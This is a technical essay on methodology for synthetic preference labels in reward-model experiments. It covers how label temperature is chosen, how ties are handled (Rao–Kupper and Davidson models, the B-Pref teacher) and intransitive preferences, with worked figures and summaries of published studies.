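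The last column comes from the first gradient step of an idealized proxy, whose score is a weighted sum of features that include the gold score. The step moves the proxy toward the gold score in proportion to the average of Δ(y − 1/2). This average is 0.56 for deterministic labels and 0.36 for sampled labels at T = 1. The random part of the gradient is about the same size in both cases, so sampled labels need about (0.56/0.36)² ≈ 2.4 times as many comparisons to reach the same signal-to-noise ratio. This calculation covers only how fast the proxy starts to learn which responses are better. Later in training, sampled labels have an advantage because they let the proxy learn the size of the score gaps.

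### Why T = 1 has no fixed meaning

Multiplying all gold scores and the temperature by 3 leaves every label probability unchanged. A temperature is therefore meaningful only together with the scale of the scores, and reward models have no common scale. If a gold model's raw scores have a standard deviation of 3, labels sampled from them at T = 1 agree with the deterministic labels 88% of the time. If the scores are first rescaled to a standard deviation of 1 and T stays at 1, agreement falls to 72.5%, even though the gold model still ranks every response the same way.

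Rescaling the scores to a variance of 1 doesn't fully determine the agreement rate either, because some of the variance may lie between prompts. A gold model may score nearly all answers to an easy question higher than nearly all answers to a hard one. If half of the variance comes from the prompts, two responses to the same prompt differ less than assumed in the table, and agreement at T = 1 drops to about 67%. Aouad and colleagues' labels show the same dependence. At T = 1, their sampled labels differed from the deterministic ones for 33.6% of pairs, the rate expected at T = 1.5 in the standard-normal example.

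Control tasks, where a known reward function takes the place of a gold model, give more extreme cases. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to adapt to new tasks from preferences alone. They sampled labels by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the difference in total reward between two attempts, with no temperature or rescaling. This made the labels very noisy in their navigation task and practically deterministic in their robot-arm task. In the navigation task, an attempt earns 1 if the agent reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't, so a success beats a failure only 73% of the time. In the robot-arm task, the reward at each of 150 steps is minus the distance to the target. If one attempt stays closer by an average of 0.1, the gap is 15, and the worse attempt wins about three times in 10 million.

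Setting the range of the reward in a theoretical paper requires the same choice. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) assumes Bradley–Terry labels from a true reward between 0 and a maximum, R_max. If R_max is 1, the best response beats the worst only 73% of the time. If R_max is 10, the best response loses to the worst about once in 22,000 comparisons. The maximum reward therefore limits how reliable the labels can be, as a temperature would.

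### Choosing a temperature

One option is to sample labels from the gold model's raw scores without rescaling them (T = 1). Developers usually train gold models on human choices with the Bradley–Terry loss, so σ(Δ) estimates how often a person would prefer A. T = 1 is the most natural choice if these estimates are accurate for the responses in the experiment. But a gold model trained to predict numerical ratings has no Bradley–Terry scale, and one that has overfitted its training data will give probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

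Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) risked overfitting in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. They trained 13B gold models on human comparisons for three epochs, kept the version with the lowest validation loss, and then used the gold models to relabel the same comparisons for their 7B proxies. A model's score gaps are usually larger on pairs it was trained on, so sampling from those gaps probably produced fewer wrong labels than it would have on new responses. An experimenter can check for this by finding the T at which σ(Δ/T) predicts human comparisons held out from the gold model's training with the lowest loss.

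The temperature can also be chosen to match the rate at which human annotators agree with each other. If two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, the matching temperature in the standard-normal example is about 0.6. Looking up 73% in the column for agreement with the deterministic label would wrongly give T = 1, where two sampled labels agree on only 64% of pairs. The method treats all human disagreement as random noise around a shared score, which is a strong assumption when annotators have different tastes.

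Another method is to fix the average probability that the better response wins. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, did this in three simulated control problems: setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and steering vehicles in traffic. They scaled each reward so that this average was 0.9, to make label noise comparable between tasks whose rewards differ enormously. In the insulin task, for example, the patient's death subtracts 10 trillion points. They also rescaled because they had fitted the reward function that produced their labels to deterministic, error-free rankings, which leave the scale of the scores arbitrary.

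In the standard-normal example, a mean of 0.9 corresponds to T = 0.27. But very different sets of labels can have that mean. The better response could win 90% of the time on every pair, or always win on four fifths of the pairs and win half the time on the rest. The mean also depends on which pairs are averaged. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues computed it over trajectories saved during training, but they collected labels for imagined trajectories, chosen because the current reward estimates disagreed about them. The error rate among those labels could therefore have been well above or below 10%.

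Fixing the mean probability is the easiest of the three methods to reproduce, and fitting T to unseen human choices has the clearest connection to real annotators. With any of them, the experimenter has to choose T using pairs like those that will receive labels.

### What published experiments do

| Study | Source of the scores | Labeling rule | Temperature or scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6B gold model | Deterministic, after a trial of sampling | None given for the trial |
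| Zhang and colleagues | 13B gold models | Sampled, then 30% of pairs mislabeled at random | None given |
| Hong and colleagues | ArmoRM | Deterministic | Not needed |
| Aouad and colleagues | 70B gold model | Deterministic and sampled, in separate runs | T = 1 |
| *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* | Gold model | Deterministic | Not needed |
| Dong and colleagues | Known reward in control tasks | Sampled | Unscaled rewards, no temperature given |
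| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Known reward in control tasks | Sampled and deterministic, in separate runs | Mean probability of 0.9 when sampled |

Gao and colleagues tried sampling labels but report the result only in a footnote, where they write that they "observed noisier results". They don't give a temperature or say what was noisier. The noise could have been in the training loss, in the differences between proxies trained on different random draws, or in the overoptimization curves. The calculation for early training suggests that the effect could have been large, since at T = 1 on standard-normal scores, their 90,000 training comparisons would have been equivalent to about 37,000 deterministic ones. It is understandable that they preferred deterministic labels in a study that had to fit smooth curves to many proxies, but the footnote is not evidence that sampled labels are worse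 in general. A larger dataset or a lower temperature might have removed the problem.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared 2,000 sampled labels with 1,000 deterministic ones. On one of the two traffic objectives, the learned reward's rank correlation with the true reward was 0.90 in both conditions. They fitted the reward with the cross-entropy loss for sampled labels and with a linear program for deterministic ones. Because both the fitting method and the number of labels differed, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labeling rule.

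The choice of pairs can affect label noise as much as the labeling rule does. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) used a learned preference model, without a separate gold model, to create extra training data for reward models. The simplest version of its method deterministically labels A as preferred whenever the model's probability for A exceeds 0.5. The main method draws 64 responses to a prompt and pairs the best with the worst. If the 64 scores were independent and standard normal, the average gap between best and worst would be about 4.7, and sampling labels at T = 1 would reverse only about 1% of them, compared with 27.5% for random pairs. A study that samples its labels but selects pairs with large gaps may therefore have almost no label noise.

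### What an unstated rule hides

Readers can't tell how much a proxy could still improve from its accuracy on held-out comparisons unless they know the labeling rule. With deterministic labels, an accuracy of 72% means that the proxy orders more than a quarter of the pairs wrongly. With labels sampled at T = 1 from standard-normal scores, 72% is nearly the best possible accuracy, because even a perfect copy of the gold model would match only 72.5% of the labels and have a loss of 0.54.

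The proxies that Zhang and colleagues trained had validation accuracies of 69% on one dataset and 76% on the other. If the team had reversed 30% of the validation labels, no proxy could be expected to exceed 70%, so the 76% figure rules out this simplest reading of their description. They may have mislabeled only the training data. Or "mislabeling" may mean that they replaced 30% of the labels with coin flips. Half of those would be right by chance, so the limit would be 85%. These readings imply different amounts of noise, and the reported accuracies don't show which is correct.

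The temperature T also affects reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Halving T doubles a well-trained proxy's scores, which has the same effect as halving the penalty weight. Two studies with the same gold model, policy and penalty weight could therefore find different amounts of overoptimization because they used different temperatures, even if both proxies ranked every response correctly.

Stating T prevents this confusion only if the paper also gives the spread of the score gaps between responses to the same prompt. It is simpler to report the share of sampled labels that favor the response with the lower gold score. This share doesn't depend on the gold model's units, and experimenters can count it directly from the dataset. Aouad and colleagues' 33.6% is an example.

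## How should ties and near-ties be labelled?

Deterministic labels are undefined when the gold model gives two responses the same score, so the experimenter needs a separate rule for ties. Sampled labels don't require this rule, because a score gap of zero gives each response a 50% chance of winning. Some experimenters also treat small gaps as ties, to imitate annotators who can't tell two responses apart. Doing so can affect many more labels than exact ties do.

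### When two scores are equal

Two different responses almost never tie if the gold model's scores are continuous and precise, but rounding makes ties more common. Language models often compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. Between 4 and 8 it can represent only multiples of 1/32, and between 16 and 32 only multiples of 1/8. If the two scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, about 0.9% of pairs tie at a spacing of 1/32 and 3.5% at a spacing of 1/8. Converting the scores to a more precise format afterwards doesn't restore the lost digits.

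Judges that give whole-number ratings produce far more ties, about 27% of pairs if the scores have the same spread before rounding. The reward model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) assigns a probability to each whole-number rating, and its training objective counts only outcomes in which the preferred response gets a strictly higher rating. If the model gives each of two responses a 50% chance of a 6 and a 50% chance of a 7, each response has a 25% chance of winning, and there is a 50% chance of a tie. An experimenter who used such a model as the gold model would have to decide how to treat the probability of a tie.

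### How a default rule creates a position bias

A carelessly written program might label the first response as preferred unless the second scores higher, which gives every tie to the first response. If 27% of pairs tie, the first response wins 63.5% of all comparisons, even when the higher-scoring response in the remaining pairs is equally likely to be in either position.

This does little harm if the order of the responses is random and the proxy scores each one separately, because the rule then works like a coin flip. But suppose the experimenter always lists policy A's response before policy B's. If the policies are equally good and the proxy can distinguish their styles, it will learn to score A's style about 0.55 higher, which is the log-odds of 63.5%.

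Shuffling each pair before labeling prevents this, but a model that reads both responses together could still learn to favor whichever comes first. Testing explicitly for equality solves both problems.

### Coin flips, dropped pairs and labels of 0.5

For an exact tie, a soft label of 0.5 is better than a coin flip, unless the experimenter wants to imitate annotators who had to pick a winner. It has the same average effect on the proxy without the noise. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove more generally, in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, that any labels whose average equals the true preference probability give the same expected loss, and that replacing 0-or-1 labels with finer ones never makes it easier for the proxy to fit random noise.

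Dropping tied pairs is simple and loses little data when ties are rare, but it removes examples that would show the proxy that two responses can be equally good. Developers also drop near-ties from human data. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3 team collected four levels of preference strength, merged the top two and discarded pairs where one response was only slightly or marginally better.

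Near-ties are harder to label. If every pair with a reward gap below some threshold gets a label of 0.5, the proxy learns to treat those gaps as zero. But at T = 1, the better response in a pair with a gap of 0.5 should win 62% of the time. Liu, Pan and colleagues avoid this error by randomizing whether a pair is labelled a tie. For a pair with this gap, their procedure gives a label of 1 with a probability of 24% and a label of 0.5 otherwise, which averages 0.62. The label has about a fifth of the variance of an ordinary sampled label. The worse response never wins, and the proxy can learn the size of the gap from how often similar pairs tie.

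### Treating a tie as a third outcome

An experimenter can also record "tie" as a label of its own and train the proxy to predict three outcomes. This requires a formula for how often ties occur. The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, adds a parameter θ ≥ 1 to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A wins) = σ(Δ − log θ)

P(B wins) = σ(−Δ − log θ)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

Each response's probability of winning is computed with log θ subtracted from its score, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With θ = 1 there are no ties, and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) uses the model in reverse, to turn the wins and ties of a tournament between arguments into scores for training.

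Davidson's model, from 1970, has a parameter ν ≥ 0:

P(A wins) = e^(Δ/2) / (e^(Δ/2) + e^(−Δ/2) + ν)

P(B wins) = e^(−Δ/2) / (e^(Δ/2) + e^(−Δ/2) + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^(Δ/2) + e^(−Δ/2) + ν)

The table applies both models to the earlier pair with gold scores of 1.2 and 0.7, so Δ = 0.5. With θ = 2 and ν = 1, both models predict that two equally good responses tie a third of the time. The last two columns show the gap a standard proxy would learn from many such labels if the experimenter replaced ties with coin flips or dropped them.

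| Model | A wins | B wins | Tie | Learned gap with coin flips | Learned gap without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rao–Kupper, θ = 2 | 45.2% | 23.3% | 31.5% | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 41.9% | 25.4% | 32.6% | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Dropping the ties leaves the ratio of wins unchanged under Davidson's model, so the proxy still learns the correct gap. Under the Rao–Kupper model, dropping them makes the learned gap too large. The models also differ for clear preferences. At a gap of 4, Rao–Kupper predicts ties for 2.6% of pairs and Davidson for 11.7%.

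In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) prove that a standard reward model learns reward gaps that are too small if annotators follow the Rao–Kupper model and settle ties at random. The error is at most log[(1 + θ²)/2θ], which is 0.22 for θ = 2 and 0.96 for θ = 5. Larger true gaps still produce larger learned gaps, so a proxy that fitted these labels perfectly would rank every response correctly. The error would then affect reinforcement learning but not best-of-n sampling.

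### The B-Pref teacher

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a simulated teacher that combines several labeling rules. B-Pref is a benchmark for training simulated robots from preferences. The teacher compares two segments, which are short clips of a robot's behavior, using the true reward that the robot earned in each. It produces a label in four steps:

1. **Skip threshold.** If both segments have a total reward below δ_skip, the teacher discards the pair. This imitates a person who sees nothing worth rewarding in either clip.
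2. **Equality threshold.** If the totals differ by less than δ_equal, the label is 0.5.
3. **Rationality constant and recency discount.** Otherwise the teacher samples a winner with Bradley–Terry probabilities. The rationality constant β is 1/T. The discount γ gives later steps more weight, to imitate a person who mostly remembers the end of a clip. With γ = 0.9 and 50 steps, the last 10 steps carry 65% of the weight.
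4. **Mistake probability.** The teacher reverses the label with probability ε, whatever the gap.

Gold scores are often negative, so if an experimenter adapts this procedure to a gold reward model with a skip threshold of 0, the first step would discard every pair in which both scores are negative. The recency discount also has no direct equivalent when the gold model gives one score to a whole response.

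Lee and colleagues compared an error-free teacher, the Oracle, with five others that each change one setting. They set the Skip and Equal thresholds to 10% of the current policy's average reward per segment. If that average were 30, the threshold would be 3. The table shows how each teacher would then label a pair of segments with total rewards of 31 and 29.

| Teacher | Changed setting | Label |
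|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | 31 wins |
| Stoc | β = 1 | 31 wins with a probability of 88% |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | 31 wins with a probability of 90% |
| Equal | δ_equal = 3 | 0.5 |
| Skip | δ_skip = 3 | 31 wins, since the totals are not both below 3 |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | The segment with more recency-weighted reward wins |

The Oracle has its own position bias. It prefers the first segment only if that segment's total is strictly higher, so exact ties always go to the second.

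Lee and colleagues trained robots with two algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, on two walking tasks and two manipulation tasks, with ten runs per condition. On the Quadruped task, in which a four-legged robot learns to walk, the Equal and Skip teachers led to better results than the Oracle. Both algorithms often did badly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers, which can prefer the worse segment. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) later used the Mistake teacher to test a method for filtering out wrong labels, because that teacher had proved especially harmful.

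Lee and colleagues don't explain why the error-free Oracle teacher did worse than one that declares ties. One possible reason is that the Oracle's labels push the reward model to separate nearly equal segments as strongly as very different ones, while labels of 0.5 let it score nearly equal segments alike. This can't explain the Skip teacher's success, because the algorithm for that teacher discards pairs in which both segments score low and keeps close pairs of good segments, although Lee and colleagues describe it as skipping pairs with similar behaviors. The Skip result is therefore not evidence for discarding near-ties.

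### Does keeping ties improve a reward model?

The most relevant test for synthetic labels comes from Liu, Pan and colleagues, who used a 27B reward model as the gold model. They trained 1B and 2B proxies on four versions of the same data, using a temperature of 20/3 so that preference strengths resembled those in two widely used preference datasets. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, which differs from the training data.

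| Possible labels | 1B proxy | 2B proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, sampled | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| 0, 0.5 or 1 | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Soft labels | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Allowing ties improved accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points in both proxies, but by at most 0.3 points on held-out pairs from the training dataset. The labels with ties were also less noisy than the sampled ones, which may account for the whole gain. When the team repeated the experiment on the 1B proxy with a hinge loss, allowing ties raised its RewardBench accuracy by only 0.4 points.

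In a second experiment, Liu, Pan and colleagues kept the number of comparisons at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. The 1B proxy's RewardBench accuracy was 76.6% with no ties, 76.7% with 25%, 75.5% with 50% and 77.5% with 75%. Across these four shares, the 2B proxy's accuracy was highest with 25% ties (84.9%) and lowest with 75% (82.4%). When every comparison was a tie, both proxies fell below 50%, since giving every response the same score fits such data perfectly.

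Ties had a much larger effect on the proxies' confidence. With no ties, the 2B proxy's loss against the gold model's soft labels was 6.48, compared with 0.69 for predicting 50% on every pair. With 25% ties, its loss was 0.60. The untied pairs had deterministic labels, which put no limit on the size of the proxy's scores. Mixing in labels of 0.5 largely prevented the overconfidence.

Liu, Ge and Zhu tested the Rao–Kupper model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. They asked two language models to find ties among more than 160,000 human comparisons. Llama found 847 and Qwen found 3,553, so the number of ties depended heavily on the judge. Policies trained with the Rao–Kupper model did better against those trained with standard DPO as the share of ties in the data grew, and their advantage was largest when the data contained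 only ties. The ties-only comparison is a weak test, because standard DPO has to learn from a winner in every pair, even though the judge saw no difference between the responses.

Liu, Pan and colleagues object that the Rao–Kupper model adds a parameter that researchers have to tune, and would need more parameters for more levels of preference. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) learn the boundaries between levels from the data, so researchers don't have to tune them by hand. With three levels and symmetric boundaries, their model is the same as Rao–Kupper. They trained three language models on two human datasets with seven levels of preference, including "about equal", and compared their approach with three simpler ways of using preference strength.

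The results were mixed. The symmetric version of their method, which they call the most effective, had the best average score in 7 of 12 comparisons across six trained models and two benchmarks. On RewardBench, one of their models made 282 errors, against 433 for a standard Bradley–Terry model, and its average score gap on wrongly ordered pairs was 0.50, against 3.83. The smaller gaps could partly reflect smaller scores overall, since the team penalized large boundaries and trained for eight epochs, long enough for a standard model's scores to grow. The experiments also don't separate the effect of keeping ties from the effect of using the other levels.

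These studies give good evidence that ties limit a proxy's confidence and some evidence that ties improve its accuracy on unfamiliar data. They don't show whether ties delay overoptimization, because none of them optimized a policy against proxies trained with and without ties and compared the gold scores.

### What a proxy loses when close pairs disappear

Dropping close pairs makes a proxy look more accurate if the experimenter also drops them from the validation data. Suppose gold scores are standard normal and the proxy estimates each gap with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. The proxy then orders 80% of all pairs correctly, but only 68% of those with a gold gap below 1. Removing those pairs raises its validation accuracy to 94%, although the proxy hasn't changed.

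Optimization depends on comparisons between responses with close scores, which the filter removes. Among 100 responses with standard-normal scores, the best and second-best differ by only 0.36 on average. A dataset restricted to gaps above 1 mostly teaches the proxy to tell good responses from mediocre or bad ones. The proxy can still learn to rank the best responses if the qualities that separate good from bad also separate excellent from good. If excellent responses differ in some subtler way, such as one wrong step in a long proof, the filtered data may contain few examples of that difference. Pairing the best of 64 responses with the worst, as Pace and colleagues did, has a similar effect.

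A result from Lee and colleagues suggests that close pairs are worth keeping. They compared ways of choosing which segments to label on the Quadruped task with the Equal teacher. Choosing pairs the reward model was uncertain about produced more 0.5 labels than other methods, but also higher returns.

Filtering out close pairs is more justified when labels are sampled, because most of the wrong labels fall on those pairs. Deterministic gold labels are free of such mistakes, apart from rounding errors, so dropping close pairs discards information without making the remaining labels more reliable. An experimenter who still wants to filter the training data should leave the validation data unfiltered and report accuracy separately for small and large score gaps.

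## Does it matter that labels from a score are transitive?

A gold model that scores each response separately puts all the responses to a prompt in one order. Deterministic labels follow that order, so they can never form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as human judgments can. Synthetic labels might therefore be easier for a proxy to learn, and might make overoptimization look milder than human labels would. But sampled labels do form cycles, and where preferences are cyclic, there is no single true score against which to measure overoptimization.

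### Transitive labels and transitive probabilities

Suppose the gold scores of A, B and C are 1, 0.5 and 0, and an experimenter samples one label for each pair at T = 1. The probability is 62% that A beats B, 62% that B beats C, and 27% that C beats A. All three happen 10.4% of the time, forming a cycle. The opposite cycle, in which B beats A, A beats C and C beats B, is equally likely, so about 21% of such triples are cyclic. Coin flips would give 25%, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. If the gold scores are independent and standard normal, about 15% of random triples are cyclic at T = 1, 7% at T = 0.5 and 3% at T = 0.27.

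Under Bradley–Terry probabilities, a preference cycle among any three responses is equally likely to run in either direction, because the score gaps around the cycle add up to zero. Over many labels the cycles cancel, and a scalar proxy can still recover the gold gaps. If a cycle runs more often in one direction, it cannot have come from Bradley–Terry probabilities, and a scalar proxy cannot fit it no matter how much data is available.

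A dataset with one pair per prompt can't contain a cycle within a single prompt. But the labels used to train a proxy could still form a cycle across many prompts, for instance if annotators tended to choose accurate answers over friendly ones, friendly ones over short ones, and short ones over accurate ones.

Transitive labels can also be worthless. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that puts the items in a random order and labels every comparison to match. Its labels never form a cycle, but the next run gives a different order.

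### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

For probabilities, transitivity comes in several strengths. Suppose A beats B at least half of the time, and B beats C at least half of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that A also beats C at least half of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires more:

P(A beats C) ≥ max[P(A beats B), P(B beats C)]

The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both conditions, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps. It is stricter than either, since it fixes the third probability exactly. The table shows the case where A beats B and B beats C, each 70% of the time.

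| How often A beats C | Weak | Strong | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| 60% | Satisfied | Violated | Violated |
| 75% | Satisfied | Satisfied | Violated |
| 84% | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |

In the 60% case, a scalar proxy can get the order right but not the gaps between scores. If the dataset contains each pair equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives about 60% for A over B, 60% for B over C and 70% for A over C. The proxy's largest gap is between A and C, where the real preference is weakest. This error matters for reinforcement learning but not for best-of-n sampling.

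Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no exact ties, some scalar reward agrees with the majority on every pair if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. However, training with the Bradley–Terry loss does not always find that reward. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. These preferences contain no cycle, and a reward that agrees with the majority ranks A first. But when all pairs are equally common, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate, which is 51% for A and 69.5% for B, so the proxy ranks B first.

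### How transitive people form a cyclic majority

A group can have cyclic preferences even if every member has a consistent ranking. Suppose a third of the annotators rank three responses A > B > C, a third rank them B > C > A, and a third rank them C > A > B. Then two thirds of the group prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is called the Condorcet paradox in voting theory.

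A scalar reward model trained on equal numbers of all three comparisons gives the responses equal scores. Its loss is lowest when it predicts the same probability for each step around the cycle, so the three score gaps are equal. The gaps also add up to zero, so each one is zero. The model therefore predicts 50% for every pair and has a loss of 0.693 nats (the unit of a loss calculated with natural logarithms). A model that predicted two thirds for each step would have a loss of 0.637. More data or a larger network doesn't reduce the difference of 0.057, because no set of scores gives a lower loss than equal scores.

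The result changes if some pairs are missing. If the data only compares A with B and B with C, the model fits it perfectly by scoring A 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C. It then predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, but C actually beats A 67% of the time. The choice of which pairs to label therefore determines which response ranks highest.

In a simulation by Liu, Long and colleagues, about 6% of all possible mixtures of the six rankings of three responses produced a cyclic majority. They also prove that the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows, and conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences.

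The theorem establishes only that a cycle exists, which is a much weaker claim than it may seem. If three annotators each rank three responses at random, their majority preference is cyclic with a probability of 1 in 18. Ten responses contain 120 triples, so we should expect six or seven of them to be cyclic, even though 94% of triples are transitive. In the more general version of the theorem, each annotator's ranking is drawn from a model whose pairwise probabilities have the Bradley–Terry form, so with enough annotators and unequal qualities, the majority would settle into a single order. The cycles in the theorem come from the small size of the panel and are not evidence that the wider population has cyclic preferences.

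### Can one person's preferences be cyclic?

Transitivity is one of the axioms from which von Neumann and Morgenstern derived a utility function in 1947. The RLHF Book's lecture on preferences uses their theorem to justify fitting a scalar reward, but warns that human preferences can be intransitive when the choices are complex.

Amos Tversky ran the classic experiment in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He offered people pairs of gambles from a series of five. The first paid $5.00 with a probability of 7/24, and each later gamble offered a slightly better chance of a slightly smaller prize, down to $4.00 with a probability of 11/24. Some participants chose the larger prize when the gambles were neighbors in the series but the better odds when comparing the first with the last, so their choices formed a cycle. We would expect these choices from someone who ignores small differences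 in probability but notices large ones.

People also choose inconsistently when they see the same pair twice, so an apparent cycle may be noise. Iverson and Falmagne reanalyzed Tversky's data in 1985 and found that only one of his eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity by more than chance would explain. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, objected to the test itself, because a person whose ranking is always transitive but changes over time can violate weak stochastic transitivity, just as the votes of the three groups above do. They found little evidence of intransitivity once they allowed for such changes. The case for cyclic preferences within one person is therefore much weaker than Tversky's result suggests, and disagreement between annotators is a more plausible source of cycles in preference data.

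Human preference data for language models is poorly suited to testing whether people's preferences are transitive. Datasets with one pair per prompt can't show a cycle, which requires comparisons between all three pairs of three responses. When annotators rank several responses at once, the pairs taken from that ranking are transitive by construction. A cycle can appear only if annotators judge all three pairs separately, and researchers can distinguish cycles from noise only if they collect repeated judgments of each pair.

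### Cycles in the judgments of language models

Repeated judgments are cheap to collect from large language models (LLMs), and several teams have counted cycles in LLMs' choices between two responses. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two OpenAI models compare three systems' answers to each instruction in the AlpacaEval benchmark. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which presents a large dataset of human preferences between long answers, reports cycle rates for three LLM judges.

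| Source | Judge | Triples that violate transitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0% to 8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9% to 22.9% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Llama-4 | 12.2% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Four models, judging coherence | 0.8% to 4.1% |
| Coin flips | | 25% |

A rate of this size does not prove that preferences are cyclic. Labels sampled at T = 1 from standard-normal scores have a rate of 15%, even though the true preferences are transitive. The comparison is loose, because a judge's rate depends on how close the responses are, and because Xu and colleagues reduced randomness by averaging repeated judgments in both orders. But most of the measured rates are low enough for noise alone to explain them.

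Other details also point to noise. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was highest, at 8.5%, when the three systems were of similar quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo was close to coin flips whatever the systems' quality, and Xu and colleagues suspect that it couldn't tell good answers from bad ones. Position bias was part of the problem. When they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, they found no cycle among 20 systems.

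Gupta and Kumar stress that despite the low overall rates, between 33% and 67% of documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the criterion. However, each document's eight summaries form 56 triples, so if each triple had an independent 1% chance of being cyclic, 43% of documents would still have at least one cycle. One judge's worst document, in which 30.4% of triples were cyclic, is stronger evidence that cycles are concentrated in particular documents. Gupta and Kumar also tried removing all cycles by reversing as few judgments as possible. This did not consistently improve agreement with human rankings, which they take as evidence that the cycles were scattered noise.

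*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) reports more success. Removing cycles from preference data improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning, and the paper concludes that most cycles come from noise. *ELSPR* (2025) proposes a similar filter for the data used to train LLM evaluators. Such a filter could help just by removing unreliable labels, so the improvement doesn't show that cycles themselves are harmful.

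Two studies suggest that noise is not the whole explanation, though one provides stronger evidence than the other. Pokharel and colleagues had LLMs rank homeless households and emergency patients by urgency. As they added cases, the LLMs' consistency leveled off, whereas consistency in their Bradley–Terry simulations kept rising. But under Bradley–Terry, adding items from the same distribution of scores leaves the expected share of cyclic triples unchanged. Consistency in the simulations probably rose because the scores spread out as the number of items grew, so the contrast is weak evidence about the LLMs.

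*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gives better evidence. It compared LLMs' repeated choices between moral violations with three probabilistic models of transitive choice, which differ in how they explain inconsistent answers. Often no ranking of moral principles fitted the choices, even allowing for randomness. LLM judges can therefore have cyclic preferences on some subjects. A gold model that reads two responses together, like the one Raychev and colleagues used, could have them too, because its design doesn't force its choices into one order.

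### Models that can represent cycles

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace the single score with a list of numbers, in a design they call the general preference model. In the simplest version, each response is an arrow in a plane, with a length L and an angle φ, and the log-odds that response a beats response b are

s(a, b) = L(a) L(b) sin[φ(b) − φ(a)]

Three arrows of length 0.89 pointing at 0°, 120° and 240° each beat the next in the cycle with a probability of two thirds, so the model reaches the loss of 0.637 that no scalar reward model can reach. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which one coordinate of every arrow is the score and the other is a constant.

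Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested the design on cyclic labels built from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses separately on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. They took three responses and compared each pair on a different quality, so that the labels formed a cycle. The general preference model predicted all the labels correctly. A scalar model could get at most 67% right, because any single ordering of three responses matches at most two of the three labels in a cycle. The Bradley–Terry models got between 50% and 63% right. The paper likens this to random guessing, but three of the four models came close to the 67% limit.

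Results on ordinary preference data are less clear. On RewardBench, the general preference model scored 82.3% against 74.9% for Bradley–Terry when both started from a 2B language model, and 91.9% against 90.6% with an 8B model. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained both kinds of model from the same two language models and found that the advantage nearly disappeared on a newer benchmark, RewardBench 2.

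| Model | 2B, RewardBench 2 | 8B, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General preference model | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| Hybrid of both | 57.6% | 71.0% |

Huang and colleagues designed the hybrid, which adds a Bradley–Terry score gap to the cyclic term. A general preference model with a single plane can't represent a response that beats every member of a cycle, because a response only beats arrows within the half-circle on one side of it, and three arrows that form a cycle can't all lie within one half-circle. The hybrid can represent such a response by giving it a high enough score.

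Even the hybrid's gains of 0.9 to 1.7 points over Bradley–Terry don't show that human preferences are cyclic. Both benchmarks test whether a model ranks designated correct answers above incorrect ones, a task that contains no cycles. The extra outputs may help for another reason, such as making training easier.

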